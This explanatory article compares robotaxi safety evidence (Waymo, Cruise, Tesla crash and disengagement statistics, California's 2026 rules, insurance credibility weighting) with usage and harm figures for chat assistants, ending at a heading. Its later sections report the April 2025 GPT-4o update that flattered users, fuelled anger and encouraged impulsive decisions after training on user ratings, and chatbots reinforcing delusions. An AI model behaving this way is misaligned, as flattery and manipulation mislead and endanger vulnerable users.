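Many cars in a fleet can fail at once without a fault in the driving software. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions where the lights were out, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that a surge in these requests had delayed the responses.

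A surge in requests for remote assistance is hard to foresee from ordinary service. Waymo's California cars made about 73 stops an hour with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. If 30 remote workers each needed one minute per request, they could handle 1,800 requests an hour, about 25 times the usual number, and cars would hardly wait on a normal day. But if a power cut made 1,500 cars request help at once, the last one would wait 50 minutes. A larger fleet with the same support staff would wait longer, even if the software had not changed.

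Crowds can have a similar effect. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, onlookers filmed Waymo cars apparently blocking streets in San Francisco. Waymo told reporters that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several vehicles, according to Gizmodo.

Stalled cars are most dangerous when they block an ambulance or a fire engine. California's April 2026 rules address this. Sierra Daily News reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area and keep others from entering. Police can also cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Under these rules, regulators judge how quickly an operator responds in an emergency, regardless of its crash rate.

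The Highway Patrol incident on 6 November was also a failure at an emergency scene. It happened during a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow everyone behind them, usually so that crews can clear the road ahead. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report, this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

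Shared software also has a large advantage, because a correction reaches every car. After finding the school-bus fault, Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, and in June it updated 3,871 in two weeks. Nobody can correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers that quickly. The harm from a shared fault therefore depends on how soon the company notices it and whether the correction works.

### Evidence that a record carries over

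Waymo's results in Atlanta are the best evidence that a good record in some cities predicts a good one elsewhere. In June 2026, Waymo reported its first results there, from 5.4 million miles. Its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and both differences were statistically significant. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in Waymo's announcement that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions.

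Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but this adds little evidence of safety. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had none about 30% of the time.

The general result should repeat in other cities, because nearly half of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, and every city has intersections. A car that watches in all directions and never gets distracted should do well at them in Atlanta if it does well in Phoenix. Floods vary more from place to place, and Georgia was one of the states where flash floods made Waymo pause service. Waymo could have a good crash rate in Georgia and still have a problem with floods there, because the crash rate mostly reflects common situations.

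The IIHS results for Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco point the same way.

Waymo has replaced its software many times while its crash rate stayed low. This is evidence that the company can produce safe releases, an ability that may last longer than any one version. The sample size for judging that ability is the number of releases, even if they have driven hundreds of millions of miles. If a company had made 20 major releases without a disastrous one, the chance of disaster in the next could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for five cities with good results gives 45% for the next city. These limits are pessimistic because they ignore everything else the company knows about the new release or city.

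An average over several million miles can also hide a high collision rate at the start. The Los Angeles data show about 8 collisions in Waymo's first 140,000 driverless miles there, in 2023. At the following year's rate, the expected number would be 2, and 8 or more would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The early rate may be overstated, because the collision count may include test drives with a human at the wheel, while the mileage excludes them. Even so, a company entering a new city has reason to start with few cars.

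### How insurers combine old and new experience

Insurers have to put a number on this problem. When a robotaxi company enters a new city, its insurer must set a price before there are any local claims, and then decide how quickly to let local experience change it. The usual method is credibility weighting, which mixes a city's own record with the average of all cities:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

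Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is how much the crash rate varies from period to period within a typical city, divided by how much it varies between cities. K is large when rates vary a lot within each city, which makes a local record less informative, and small when cities differ a lot from one another, which makes the average less informative.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The crashes include minor ones and those that were other drivers' fault, so the rates are much higher than the injury rates above. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles and the four cities together had 5.59. The weight for Phoenix was 0.455, so its estimated rate was:

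0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37 crashes per million miles

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A city's own record gets half the weight only after that much driving, and its first million miles get less than 2%. An insurer using these figures would base a new city's price almost entirely on other cities' records for a long time.

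Chance alone can't explain so large a K. If crash rates within a city varied only by chance, the totals in the table would give a K of about 0.7 million miles, and Phoenix's own record would have a weight of 98%. Jang measured how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions, and found far more variation than chance would produce. This could mean that past experience quickly becomes less relevant as the software or the service changes. It could also be partly an artefact, because Waymo doesn't publish its mileage by software version and about 99% of the crashes carry the same version label. The true weight on local experience may therefore be considerably higher than the table suggests.

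Jang predicted crashes in each of four cities from data on the other three. Using a single shared rate for all cities gave very poor predictions, especially for Phoenix. Models that allowed rates to differ between cities did much better, partly because their predicted ranges were wider.

Jang also tried to give more weight to similar cities. He used a neural network to compare their road layouts, population, land use and human crash records, and to score each pair from 0 to 1. Phoenix and Austin scored 0.91, close to identical by this measure, but Austin's crash rate in the table is 3.5 times Phoenix's. Some of that gap arises because Jang divided Waymo's recent miles by each city's share of all miles to the end of 2025, which gives too few to a newer service such as Austin's. If he had used each city's share of the miles driven in 2025 alone, Austin's rate would still be about twice Phoenix's.

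The similarity scores did not predict crashes better than simpler methods. In Jang's simulations, even a correct similarity measure would need about twelve cities to show its advantage reliably.

Jang's forecasts for cities without a record should be read with caution. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below Waymo's rate in any of the four cities with a record. The forecasting formula appears to leave out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version most cars run. Including it would raise the estimates to between 4 and 7. The 95% range for Miami is also very wide, with an upper end 250 times its lower end, so this method can predict very little about a new city from more than 100 million miles in four others.

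Credibility weighting can also mislead when a fleet moves to a new kind of road. Before the first freeway trip, the weight w is zero, so the whole estimate comes from driving elsewhere. Jang's similarity measure might correct for differences in road layout, but it is based on human drivers' crashes. He warns that it may therefore miss dangers specific to automated cars, such as those involving construction zones and emergency vehicles, the two problems that led to the DMV's order in November.

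## What disengagement and crash reports let outsiders check

Outsiders who want to check a robotaxi company's safety depend on what the company chooses to publish and what regulators require it to file. Jang, for example, had to estimate Waymo's recent mileage in each city. The two main official sources in the United States have been California's disengagement reports, which companies filed from 2014 to 2026, and the federal crash reports that began in 2021.

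### Who filed disengagement reports

Every company with a California permit to test automated cars had to report its test miles and disengagements to the DMV each year. For each disengagement, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, a short description, and whether the driver or the system had ended automated driving. In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

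Companies did not have to report simulated driving, driving on private roads, or driving in other states. They could also leave out any system below Level 3, which excluded Tesla customers' driving with its supervised system. Most importantly, the reporting requirement did not apply to cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a full commercial service.

That last exclusion mattered more as robotaxi services expanded. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of 9.1 million test miles for the year to November 2023. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 4.5 million for the following year, of which 0.55 million were driverless. Yet Waymo's driverless cars drove about 18.5 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The disengagement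 reports therefore left out nearly all of the driverless driving in the state.

### How the reports became a league table

Journalists and market analysts soon began ranking companies by test miles per disengagement. Fortune (2017) put Waymo in the lead after its disengagements fell from 341 in 2015 to 124 in 2016, even though its cars drove 49% further. Claims Journal (2020) called disengagement reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

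The DMV says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies also objected to such comparisons, but publicised their own results when these were good. Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its rate, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, wrote in 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Government Technology reports that a year later another Cruise executive said the company was proud of having halved its disengagement rate.

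| Miles per disengagement | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than 5,500 | About 1,200 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2022 | About 17,000 | About 96,000 |

In five years Cruise went from far behind Waymo to far ahead of it in miles per disengagement. Some of the improvement was probably real, since Cruise had only begun testing in 2015. But a company's miles per disengagement can also change for reasons unrelated to its software.

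### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Careful safety drivers often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports. Many of these were precautions, because companies had told their drivers to take over if they had any doubt. The system can also end automated driving by itself, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the threshold for this may change. If it does, the disengagement rate can fall even though the car makes as many mistakes as before.

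Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and left out the cases where nothing bad would have happened. Suppose two companies run identical software, and each company's drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. Simulations show that 5 of each company's takeovers prevented a collision. If one company reports all 100 and the other reports only the 5, the first has 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 20,000.

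Brad Templeton writes about self-driving cars and once worked on Google's. His 4brad post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* suggests that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were probably trying to count only the takeovers that mattered for safety.

Waymo's filter is a sensible way to learn from takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applies similar simulations to 6.1 million miles of driving and reports the collisions they predicted along with the real ones. Those results come much closer to measuring safety than a count of takeovers does. But outsiders can't repeat the simulations, so they have to trust Waymo's model of what the car and everyone around it would have done.

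Miles per disengagement also depend on which roads a company tests on. Waymo's figure fell from about 29,900 in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, which the market-research firm IDTechEx attributes to more testing in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. Someone who looked only at these figures would have thought that Waymo's software had become almost four times worse. A company could also improve its ranking by moving more of its testing to easier roads.

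Companies also used their test permits for different purposes. In the 2016 reports, only Waymo and Cruise had large, general-purpose testing programmes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. A small team that tests unfinished software on difficult junctions should have many disengagements, and may learn a lot from them.

Industry-wide totals are no more useful. Two companies filed about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements reported between September 2014 and November 2018. Researchers studying the causes had to discard both companies' reports, which described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". In 2022 Apple filed 73% of the state's 8,216 reports, so that year's state average of about one disengagement every 700 miles mostly reflects how Apple tested and reported.

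Outsiders also can't convert disengagement counts into crash counts. One study reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found an average of one crash for every 178 disengagements. The 2014 to 2018 totals include 124 crashes, or one for every 1,289 disengagements. The ratio varies so much because it depends on which companies' disengagements a researcher includes.

### Cruise in 2022

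In 2022, Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with safety drivers. At Waymo's rate, it would have averaged 51 over that distance, and the chance of nine or fewer would have been less than one in a billion, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Cruise's software may have been better at avoiding takeovers, its routes may have been easier, its safety drivers may have intervened less readily, or it may have reported a smaller share of their interventions. Outsiders can't tell from the reports which explanation is right, because the reports omit the takeovers that each company chose not to count.

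Cruise lost its permits eleven months after that reporting year ended. It also led in volume at the time, with about 2.1 million miles in the year to November 2023, or 63% of California's driverless test miles (Insurance Journal, 2024). Anyone who judged safety by miles per disengagement or by driverless test mileage would have ranked Cruise first shortly before its service collapsed.

Cruise lost its permits because of how one car behaved after hitting a pedestrian and what the company disclosed about it. That doesn't prove its cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. The 2022 ranking, which was based on takeovers during miles driven with a safety driver, could not have shown either problem. A safety driver would probably have kept the car from moving again with someone underneath it, and takeover counts don't measure how candid a company is with regulators.

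### California's 2026 rules

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department had proposed expanding them, but the industry collectively objected that many disengagements are routine or discretionary. The companies had an interest in reporting less, but the evidence from the reports supports their argument.

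The table shows the four main measures that replace disengagements. The last column follows the DMV's description of its proposal in February 2026.

| New measure | What companies report | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably, if a test driver takes over because of it | Testing with a safety driver, and deployment |
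| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops driving itself and becomes stuck, and whether a person had to drive it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second (7 mph), where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Monthly totals for each type of permit | Testing and deployment |

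The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare for the new reporting. Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports and any notices police issue when a car breaks traffic law.

Hard braking is the most objective of these measures. The car's sensors record it, so neither a nervous safety driver nor a company's simulation can change the count. The company must also report what the car braked for, how far away the object was and how fast the gap was closing. An analyst could use these details to distinguish braking for nothing from braking for a pedestrian.

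The coverage is narrow, however. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph for a child loses enough speed to qualify, but its operator doesn't have to report the event if the street has a 25 mph limit. The DMV restricted the measure to faster roads to avoid collecting many harmless stops. It also dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event. Services that operate under a deployment permit, such as Waymo's, don't have to report hard braking at all.

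Companies that apply the word "malfunction" strictly could also leave out most of the mistakes that made drivers intervene. Khan and colleagues describe a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 that attributed 69% to limits in what the software could do, such as when it missed an object or predicted the wrong path, and only 14% to hardware or software that had broken down.

Uber's crash in Tempe shows how serious such an omission could be. The software that kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg was working as Uber had designed it, so if the safety driver had braked in time, Uber could have argued that there was no malfunction to report. The DMV may intend a broader meaning, since its list of causes includes construction and the behaviour of other road users. But companies will again have to judge what counts, and they may reach different answers.

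The rules also require a safety case. A company applying for a driverless testing permit must describe its argument and evidence in five areas: faults, unsafe behaviour without a fault, the AI itself, cybersecurity and operations. It doesn't have to submit all the evidence. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the case, but those experts must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public won't be able to check the full argument.

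The department also gave up some other information during the consultation. It had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, but it now receives a new version only with an application or on request. It also dropped a requirement to state how many people a company has for retrieving stranded cars and how quickly they respond, after companies said these numbers change often. Outsiders would need these numbers, among other things, to predict how a fleet will cope with the next power cut.

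### What 50,000 miles can show

Companies must now drive a minimum number of test miles before each step towards a commercial service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, first with a safety driver and then again without one. That adds up to at least 100,000 test miles before commercial deployment for light vehicles and 1 million for heavy ones, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

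According to its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV based the 50,000-mile figure on testing data from companies it had already approved for driverless testing. It chose 500,000 miles for trucks because companies had tested them extensively in other states and trucks generally travel farther and faster. It didn't derive either figure from crash statistics. Trucks can complete up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles outside California on comparable roads. Light vehicles must complete all their miles in the state because the department considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex.

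The mileage of successful applicants, including Cruise, shows how much testing the DMV has accepted, but not whether that was enough to make a car safe. To judge whether 50,000 miles is a useful threshold, the department would have to compare how much companies tested before receiving permits with how they performed afterward, and only a few companies have received permits. The DMV says it won't rely on the minimum alone and will judge each application as a whole.

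The table shows how often a fleet would drive the required distance without a crash. It uses human crash rates from earlier comparisons, which are 4.06 police-reported crashes and 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. These rates are for cars in cities, so the last column is only a rough guide for trucks.

| How dangerous the fleet is | No police-reportable crash in 50,000 miles | No serious-injury crash in 50,000 miles | No serious-injury crash in 500,000 miles |
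|---|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as human drivers | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| Ten times as dangerous | 13% | 90% | 35% |

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore provides almost no evidence about serious injuries. It provides some evidence about ordinary crashes, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence, because a safety driver prevents some of the crashes.

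The distance is long enough to reveal a very immature system. At one intervention every 13 miles, the goal Uber's cars were struggling to meet in 2018, a safety driver would have to take over about 3,800 times. At the crash rate researchers estimated in simulation, Autoware would crash about 150 times. The distance is also long enough to measure fairly common problems. If a system fails once every 1,000 miles, the company should see about 50 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%.

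So the minimum is an entry requirement, and a low one for a large company. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drive 50,000 miles in a little over three hours. A start-up with 10 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days. The FAA requires a minimum amount of service before twin-engine aircraft may fly far from an airport, but it also limits the rate of engine shutdowns. California's minimum would be more informative if the DMV published a similar limit for system failures or hard braking.

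### The federal Standing General Order

In 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes if automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. It covers both driverless cars and Level 2 systems, which a human supervises. Anyone can download the reports, and much of what outsiders know about robotaxi crashes comes from them.

Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact. The most serious category covered crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Operators also had to report crashes with minor or merely alleged property damage, which is why Teoh and colleagues had to dismiss so many of the reported crashes as minor. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised the property damage threshold to about the level at which drivers must report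 a crash to the police.

The change makes newer reports easier to compare with police records but harder to compare with older reports. Suppose a fleet had 100 reportable crashes in the first half of 2025, 30 of them scrapes below the new threshold. If it drove the same way in the second half, it would report 70. A company could present this as a 30% improvement, and an outsider would have to examine the individual crashes to find the mistake.

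A simple count of the reports can also mislead. General Motors and Cruise each filed reports for the same Cruise crashes, and the contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers filed duplicates of Waymo's reports. There were 1.7 reports per incident before Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and updates. The data also use one code for both a person driving the car remotely and a person only giving it advice, so readers can't tell from the code whether the person or the car was driving when it crashed.

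The biggest gap is mileage, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many they operate. Tesla reported two robotaxi crashes for June 2026 and Waymo reported 68, which makes Tesla look far safer unless readers know how much further Waymo's cars drove.

Researchers have sometimes filled the gap by combining sources. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) matched driverless mileage from the CPUC's quarterly files with crashes reported under the federal order, covering San Francisco between March 2022 and July 2023. It used both sources because companies in the CPUC's pilot programme reported mileage to the commission but not crashes. This method works only where a state collects mileage, and elsewhere outsiders depend on mileage figures that companies volunteer.

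NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for finding defects, not a way to produce safety scorecards. Mileage matters less for finding defects. If ten cars hit the same kind of gate, investigators should examine the software whether the fleet has driven 1 million miles or 100 million. But crash reports will miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes without a collision, so the order did not require a crash report for either.

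### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla publishes crash statistics for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance system that its customers must supervise. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate these claims. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four main criticisms:

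- Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compares them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category.
- It compares its own fairly new cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds.
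- It relies on data that cars transmit automatically, so it may miss a crash that destroys the transmitter. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

The first criticism is probably the most damaging. If towed vehicles were twice as common as airbag deployments (an invented ratio), a system exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to have half as many crashes, and a claimed reduction of 85% would really be 70%. The age of the cars probably matters less. Swiss Re's insurance data suggest people in newer cars have 15% to 20% fewer claims, and correcting for that as well would leave a reduction of a little over 60%.

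The five-second window may not matter much in sudden emergencies. At 30 mph a car travels 220 feet in five seconds, so Tesla would count most crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. A 30-second window would add some crashes that the driver caused alone. But Tesla's window could miss a crash in which the software put the car in a bad position and the driver spent more than five seconds trying to recover. The effect of missing transmissions is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the missing crashes from Tesla's data alone.

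Even a perfect version of Tesla's comparison would not measure how safely its cars drive without human supervision. In a supervised car, a person corrects the software's mistakes, and drivers can choose to use FSD mainly on easier roads. The statistics may help a customer decide whether to use the system, but they are weak evidence about Tesla's robotaxis.

Tesla acknowledges some of these limits on its safety page. It tells customers that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and warns that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems may leave some events unrecorded.

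The senators also object that Tesla regularly removes the details from its federal crash reports, which they say no other company does. Tesla claims that the details are confidential business information. The order allows such claims, and NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to accept them. Tesla's competitors file crash descriptions that the public can read, although they run the same risk of revealing to rivals which situations their software handles badly.

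Redactions matter because researchers use the descriptions to separate serious crashes from trivial ones. The IIHS team had to drop two incidents because the companies' accounts were incomplete. If a company removes every description, outsiders can still see coded details such as the date and any injuries, but often can't tell who hit whom or why.

Some details of Tesla's robotaxi crashes became public later in 2026. Alvarez used them to attribute both of the June crashes to other drivers, and Motorhead used them to identify the five crashes in which a Tesla employee was steering remotely. Without those details, all seven crashes would have counted equally against the software.

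The senators want NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim, along with reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and blocked emergency vehicles. Outsiders could then calculate Tesla's crash rate on each type of road and compare it with human drivers on the same roads, as they already can for much of Waymo's driving. Companies would have more paperwork, and some of the new categories would bring back the problem of inconsistent definitions that spoiled the disengagement reports. For example, companies may disagree about what makes a stop "sudden" unless NHTSA defines it as precisely as California has defined hard braking.

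## What usage figures show about general-purpose AI

Robotaxi operators report miles driven, which can serve as the denominator of a crash rate. Companies that offer chat assistants and AI agents usually report how many users they have, a much looser measure of how often something could go wrong.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and more than 800 million that October (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025). It passed 1 billion in July 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026) and had 1.2 billion in early November (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). More than 100 million of these users pay (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). The total is also a business target, and OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025 (Hess,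 *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry heats up*, 2026).

Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe and someone who talks to it for six hours every night each count as one weekly user. Suppose 1 billion people send 20 messages a week each, and one message in 10 million leads to serious harm (both rates are invented). That makes 2,000 cases a week. If everyone starts sending 40 messages a week, the number of cases doubles with no change in the number of users.

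Query counts are closer to miles driven, but queries vary even more in what is at stake. A question about spelling and a question about the dose of a medicine each count as one query. For agents, which carry out tasks by running code or using other software, a single request can start hours of work. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it.

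### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Calculating a rate also requires a numerator, and few AI companies publish one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an exception, estimating how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
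|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The rates also depend heavily on whether they are measured per user or per message. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per user, because one worrying message is enough to count a person who sent dozens of ordinary ones.

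The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably, and that its system has to produce some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 users who show no signs of psychosis or mania, then among 800 million users, 80,000 of the 560,000 flagged would be false alarms and 480,000 would be real cases. At 1 in 2,000, 400,000 would be false alarms and only 160,000 would be real. Any cases the system misses would raise the true number.

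### Distress and harm

Even a perfectly accurate count would measure distress among ChatGPT's users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been just as distressed without it. Some may have felt worse after using it, and others may have called a crisis line because it suggested one. The harm depends on a difference:

harm caused = users × (rate of distress with ChatGPT − rate the same people would have without it)

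Suppose 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week. The service adds 80,000 cases a week if the rate without it would be 0.14%, and prevents 80,000 if that rate would be 0.16%. OpenAI's published estimate would be the same in both cases.

Researchers can compare robotaxi crash rates with matched human crash rates. For ChatGPT, they would need a group of non-users who resemble its users in age, country and earlier mental health, and they would have to measure distress the same way in both groups. Ordinary health surveys can't supply that comparison because they rely on people's reports of their own symptoms, often over a year, whereas OpenAI looks for signs of distress in a week of conversations. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, which would make users look worse than non-users even if the chatbot helped.

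Randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT or not would remove the bias from who chooses to use it, but the study would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.15% and 0.14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 2.3 million people in each group. OpenAI has enough users to compare two versions of ChatGPT at that scale. That comparison would show which version was followed by more distress, but not how either compares with having no chatbot. To count injuries and deaths, OpenAI would also need information from outside the conversations.

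OpenAI has more control over how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. But it didn't give the starting rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, the update would leave 42,000 bad responses a week in the first case and 420 in the second.

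OpenAI published failure rates on test conversations. On its suicide test, automated graders found that 91% of the new model's responses followed the guidelines, up from 77%. OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be a mistake. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests "are not representative of average production traffic". Experts also disagree about what a good response is. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

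OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of how common these conversations are. If the percentages had stayed the same, 1.2 billion users would mean 840,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. Both totals would be 50% higher than the earlier ones, with no change in how ChatGPT behaves. They are speculative, since OpenAI expected both its methods and its users to change.

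In August 2026 the independent evaluator Transluce reported how 77 versions of AI systems responded in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still responded poorly to less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. The results are better evidence of how the models behave than any user total, but they don't show whether real users were harmed.

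Evidence from real users is more worrying and harder to turn into a rate. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. The researchers studied people who were already delusional, so their sample can't show how often this happens among all users or whether the chatbots started the delusions. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reports a failure in a system meant to limit harm. A company can fix this specific defect without knowing the overall rate, much like a robotaxi fault that leads to a recall.

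### Iterative deployment and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI releases its models in stages and learns from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It argues that tests can't anticipate everything. It says it tests extensively before launch for severe dangers it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons, but that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users" when the problems are subtler, such as changes in tone. Use can also change unexpectedly. By 2025 many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made such requests a priority in its testing.

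The quotation comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a failed update. OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

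OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the added measure, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main measure, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to confirm their impression. It trusted the users' reaction and later called that decision "the wrong call".

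The users' approval was poor evidence because the fault made the model more appealing. Suppose 60% of harmless updates and 80% of flattering ones increase use in a trial (invented figures). The likelihood ratio for an increase is then 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so a rise in use should make an observer slightly less confident that the update is harmless. Some dangerous faults in a chat assistant can therefore increase its deployment volume. This is rarely a problem with robotaxis, since few passengers would take more rides because a car drives past school buses.

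The episode supports part of the argument for iterative deployment, because OpenAI noticed in two days of real use what its tests had missed. But it didn't need hundreds of millions of users to notice, since one percent of ChatGPT's users would have been about 5 million people a week. The earlier trial had failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the responses, and a larger trial would have had the same flaw. OpenAI has since started testing for flattery before release and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch. Waymo limits how many miles its fleet may drive on new software, which is closer to what the argument supports than a full release in two days.

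This fault was also easy to notice because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million, or that makes people less likely to complain, could last much longer.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

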